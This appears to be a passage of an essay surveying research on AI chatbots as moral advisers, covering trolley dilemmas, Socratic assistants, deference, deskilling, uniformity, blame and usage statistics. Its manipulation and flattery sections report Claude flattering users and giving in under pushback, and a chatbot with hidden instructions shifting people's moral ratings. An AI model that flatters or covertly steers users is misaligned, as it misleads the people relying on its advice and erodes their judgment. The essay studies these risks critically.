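A user without a theory would be harder to advise. If they say that pulling the lever is right and pushing the man is wrong, the machine needs a rule that fits both answers, and philosophers still disagree about that rule after decades of debate. Suppose the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley stops only if it hits the one person. A machine using the rule "never use a death as a means" will advise against pulling the lever, while one using "never shove anyone" will advise pulling it. Either way, the advice rests on a principle the user may not hold.

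In practice, the adviser might give no answer, because Giubilini and Savulescu suggest building in some limits, such as a bar on advice about killing or stealing. They don't want it to serve psychopaths as readily as good people. They accept that killing is occasionally right, but think such cases are so rare that the bar would do little harm, as long as users know about it.

They also have an answer for users who find the advice repugnant. Someone who asks for utilitarian advice and is told to give away half their income might give a third instead, or decide that they aren't a utilitarian after all. Being told to push the man could prompt the same rethinking.

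### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that users are too passive when a machine draws moral conclusions from values they have chosen. Users only have to accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, they might judge little better than they did before using it. They might also never reconsider their values.

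Their alternative is modeled on Socrates in Plato's dialogues. The user proposes an answer, and the machine looks for false premises, vague words, contradictions and invalid arguments. It also points out when an opinion departs from common sense, and with the right sensors it could warn someone who is too tired or hungry to decide well. It has no moral theory of its own, and the user makes the final decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could be better than human teachers at improving people morally, but only if it builds their capacity to decide for themselves.

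Suppose a user says that the bystander should pull the lever because five lives matter more than one. The assistant might ask whether that is their only reason, and whether they would push the man for the same reason. If they wouldn't push him, it might ask what makes pushing different, then ask them to apply their new reason to the loop case. The user could end up with the same answer but understand much better why they hold it.

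Staying neutral is harder than Lara and Deckers suggest. One of their sample questions is whether the user realises that two assertions are contradictory. But "pull the lever" and "don't push the man" contradict each other only if the difference between the cases doesn't matter morally, which is what the user is trying to work out. Even a question without such an assumption can shift opinion. For example, a robot's request for clarification made a wrongful act seem more permissible.

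After ChatGPT became famous, a researcher told Nautilus that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though some companies had approached Lara about it. Anyone can now tell a chatbot to reply only with questions, and researchers have begun to build advisers that combine several language models, as in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026).

### Belief without understanding

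Philosophers such as Alison Hills object that moral deference limits a person's moral growth. Landes and colleagues, who summarise the debate, give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Nobody would find it odd to take a physicist's word about the states of matter. But someone who holds the moral belief only on another person's word can't explain it, or tell whether it also applies to eating mussels.

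The best reply is that getting the answer right sometimes matters more than understanding it. If a doctor has one minute to decide which patient gets a ventilator, the patients would presumably prefer a right decision based on good advice to a wrong one that the doctor fully understands. But the doctor needs some way to recognise a reliable adviser, and people seem to be bad at that. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which advice from the top scorers helped players no more than advice from low scorers. Moral advisers have no such scores, which probably makes the reliable ones even harder to recognise.

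Giubilini and Savulescu could add that their users supply the principles and defer to the machine only about the facts and how the principles apply to them. That reply works for the paper cup, but deferring about how a principle applies can still mean deferring on a moral question. In the footbridge case, applying double effect requires deciding whether the man's death is a means of saving the others, and in rule-based programs the answer can depend on how somebody describes the case.

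Philosophers first raised this objection about human advisers, and it applies to them as much as to machines. Landes and colleagues think deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because the model produces likely text without any commitment to truth. They add that this lack of commitment doesn't matter if users judge the model's reasons for themselves. Similarly, a friend who knows nothing about your taste in bikes can still point out that a downhill mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat five-mile commute.

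### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about what she calls moral deskilling, and Lara and Deckers use her argument against machines that would make our moral decisions for us. Deferring once could do a person no harm, but people who habitually hand over such decisions may lose confidence in making them, and with it the practice that Aristotle thought essential to a good life.

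One possible reply is that losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less in control of their life. However, they make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their own values, and moral judgment is surely one of those. A more promising reply is that an adviser can train people's judgment instead of replacing it, which is the purpose of the Socratic assistant. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) doubts that even these proposals entirely remove the risk that people will disengage.

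Someone who calls their mother before every decision runs the same risk, but she is sometimes asleep and sometimes tells them to decide for themselves. A chatbot is available all night, and Sharma and colleagues describe some users who consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first.

### One answer for millions

About half of US adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If these users take their moral questions to the same few models, the models' default answers could reach more people than any priest's. Most models tested by researchers endorse pulling the lever in the switch case, so users might seldom hear the argument against it, which Thomson eventually accepted. Lara and Deckers, following John Stuart Mill, argue that moral progress needs dissent. If everyone in the nineteenth century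 had obeyed a machine that shared its designers' views on slavery and women, nobody would have challenged those views.

An adviser that works from each user's values would avoid this, because it would tell different people different things. Chatbots already adapt to their users to some extent. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value back in about a fifth of conversations. They wonder whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. It could well be either, and designers face an awkward choice between an adviser that spreads its own view and one that confirms what its users already think.

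Agreement isn't bad in itself. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and that is progress. The objection must therefore be that a shared answer might be wrong and that its popularity would make it hard to correct. This also applies to human advisers, but less strongly, because a pope or a newspaper columnist can reach millions of people but can't answer each of them privately about their own case.

### Manipulation and flattery

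Whoever controls an adviser can change what it recommends without telling the people who use it. A chatbot with hidden instructions shifted people's moral ratings in five minutes. Lara and Deckers fear that designers would pursue their own ends. Advice can also easily turn into persuasion, and Giubilini and Savulescu hope that their adviser might one day become "perhaps even persuader".

Human advisers also manipulate people, and a machine is in one way easier to check. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times while posing as different users, which would be impractical with a human adviser. The check works only if they test the system the public is using, and GPT-4o's answers to the switch case changed within nine days.

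A chatbot can also mislead people by telling them what they want to hear. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was too ready to agree in 9% of conversations where people wanted guidance about their own lives, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude gave in more often when users argued with it. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The test was demanding because it started from real conversations in which earlier models had already given in. Other things also changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

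Commercial pressure may have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

### Shifting the blame

People who act on a machine's advice may feel that the result isn't entirely their fault. In Wolff's experiments, advice made people feel less responsible for decisions in milder dilemmas. Observers seem unwilling to accept this excuse. Myers and Everett found that they blamed people who followed an AI's advice more than people who followed a human's.

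Defenders of machine advisers can reply that users still make the decision and so remain responsible for it. That is reasonable when users have time to think and are free to disagree, but less convincing when a nurse's hospital expects her to follow the system and to explain in writing whenever she doesn't.

People also shift blame onto human advisers, who can apologise or lose their jobs. A machine can't do either in a way that would satisfy anyone, so when a user shifts blame onto it, there may be nobody to hold responsible unless the law assigns responsibility to the company.

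### What experiments could settle

Each objection combines a claim about what happens to people with a claim about what matters.

| Objection | An experiment could show | An experiment could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Whether people adopt advice without weighing reasons | Whether a correct belief is worth less without understanding |
| Lost skill | Whether people reason worse after months with an adviser | What counts as a better answer in a disputed case |
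| Uniformity | Whether users' opinions converge | Whether convergence is bad |
| Manipulation | Whether hidden instructions change judgments | Where persuasion becomes manipulation |
| Blame | Whether users feel less responsible | Whether they are less responsible |

The factual claims about deference and manipulation have the most evidence so far. The claim about skill needs much longer studies. The military cadets had an adviser for three months, but nobody tested whether they reasoned worse without it afterwards. Such a test would face the problem LaCroix raises, that there is no answer key, but it could still check whether people notice the relevant facts and treat like cases alike.

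The case for advisers also depends on whether they would bring people's choices closer to their own standards, as Giubilini and Savulescu predict of their machine. Researchers could test this by asking people for their principles, giving half the people an adviser for a month, and comparing how well each group's choices fit those principles. If the adviser made no difference, there would be little reason to accept its risks.

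### What people ask chatbots

*Values in the Wild* is the largest study of the values that a chatbot expresses in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues, at Anthropic, took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has long since replaced. The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the replies by how they treated the user's values:

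| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 42.7% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |

In the remaining conversations, the user expressed no clear values. Leaving these out raises strong resistance from 3.0% to 4.7%.

Neither figure measures how often Claude disagreed with people about morality. Strong resistance mostly meant declining to produce harmful material, such as hacking techniques, for users who seemed to value "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". Many of the other conversations weren't about moral questions. Users expressed authenticity more often than any other value, and it came up most in marketing copy, fiction and job applications.

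Anthropic's guidance study gives a better idea of how often people bring personal dilemmas to its AI. In March and April 2026, about 6% of users' conversations asked what the user should do in their own life. Ethics was one of nine topics and ranked below the fourth largest, personal finance, which accounted for 11% of these conversations. Ethics was therefore the main topic in at most about 7 of every 1,000 conversations overall. This figure excludes moral questions counted under other topics, such as whether to forgive a partner, and general questions like the trolley problem.

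Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for users who were handing over their moral judgment, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right". Anthropic puts severe cases, in which users systematically rely on Claude for moral verdicts, at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. Mild cases, such as occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values, made up between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The mild range is probably the closest of these figures to a count of how often people ask Claude what is right.

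In the moderate and severe cases, users rarely argued with the verdict. The researchers found no user who had actually adopted values that weren't their own, but they could have detected this only if the user said so in the same conversation.

All these figures come from one company and describe its own product. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford University, who complains that there is no independent source to corroborate what AI companies publish about usage. Reuel co-leads a project that collects conversations that users have agreed to share.

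### Four proposed remedies

A chatbot could decline to judge, as ChatGPT came to do with the trolley problem. That would keep it from influencing people's answers in the footbridge case. Declining is a worse policy for everyday problems, because Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had come to it when they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Researchers have counted how often models decline, but the advice experiments above did not test whether people whose chatbot refused to take a side would think harder or simply guess.

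Another proposal is for the machine to give several arguments, with caveats. The evidence on this is indirect. People's answers did not shift significantly more when AdviceAI gave good reasons for its recommendation than when it gave none, so offering more arguments may not lead people to weigh them. A reply that sets out both sides and recommends nothing might work differently, but those experiments didn't test one. The machine would also need a way to recognize questions that should not get a balanced reply, such as whether to rob a man at gunpoint.

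A machine could instead show competing values side by side. Lara and Deckers describe an app from Santa Clara University in which users rate a decision by its effects on utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and then rank these by importance. They also describe a program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users hear from Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and must repeatedly say whether they would grant his wish. Lara and Deckers don't report whether anyone judged better after using these programs. The closest test is Wolff's study of conflicting advice from an AI and a human, in which people decided by the content of the advice. That result is encouraging, but choosing between two recommendations is easier than weighing five values.

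The last proposal is to teach users. Scientific American suggests asking a friend as well as the chatbot, partly because people who seek moral advice often want closeness more than instruction. Users could also be taught to remember that the adviser is a machine, to consider its record, and to form a view before asking, but the existing experiments suggest that none of these three would help much on its own. People followed advice they knew came from ChatGPT, and AdviceAI swayed people who had just seen it give useless answers and had already judged the dilemma themselves.

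None of those people had any training, so a proper course might help. Absurd reasons already put them off, and a course could build on that by teaching people to spot reasons that are merely weak. Researchers could test the course by planting weak reasons in a chatbot's advice.
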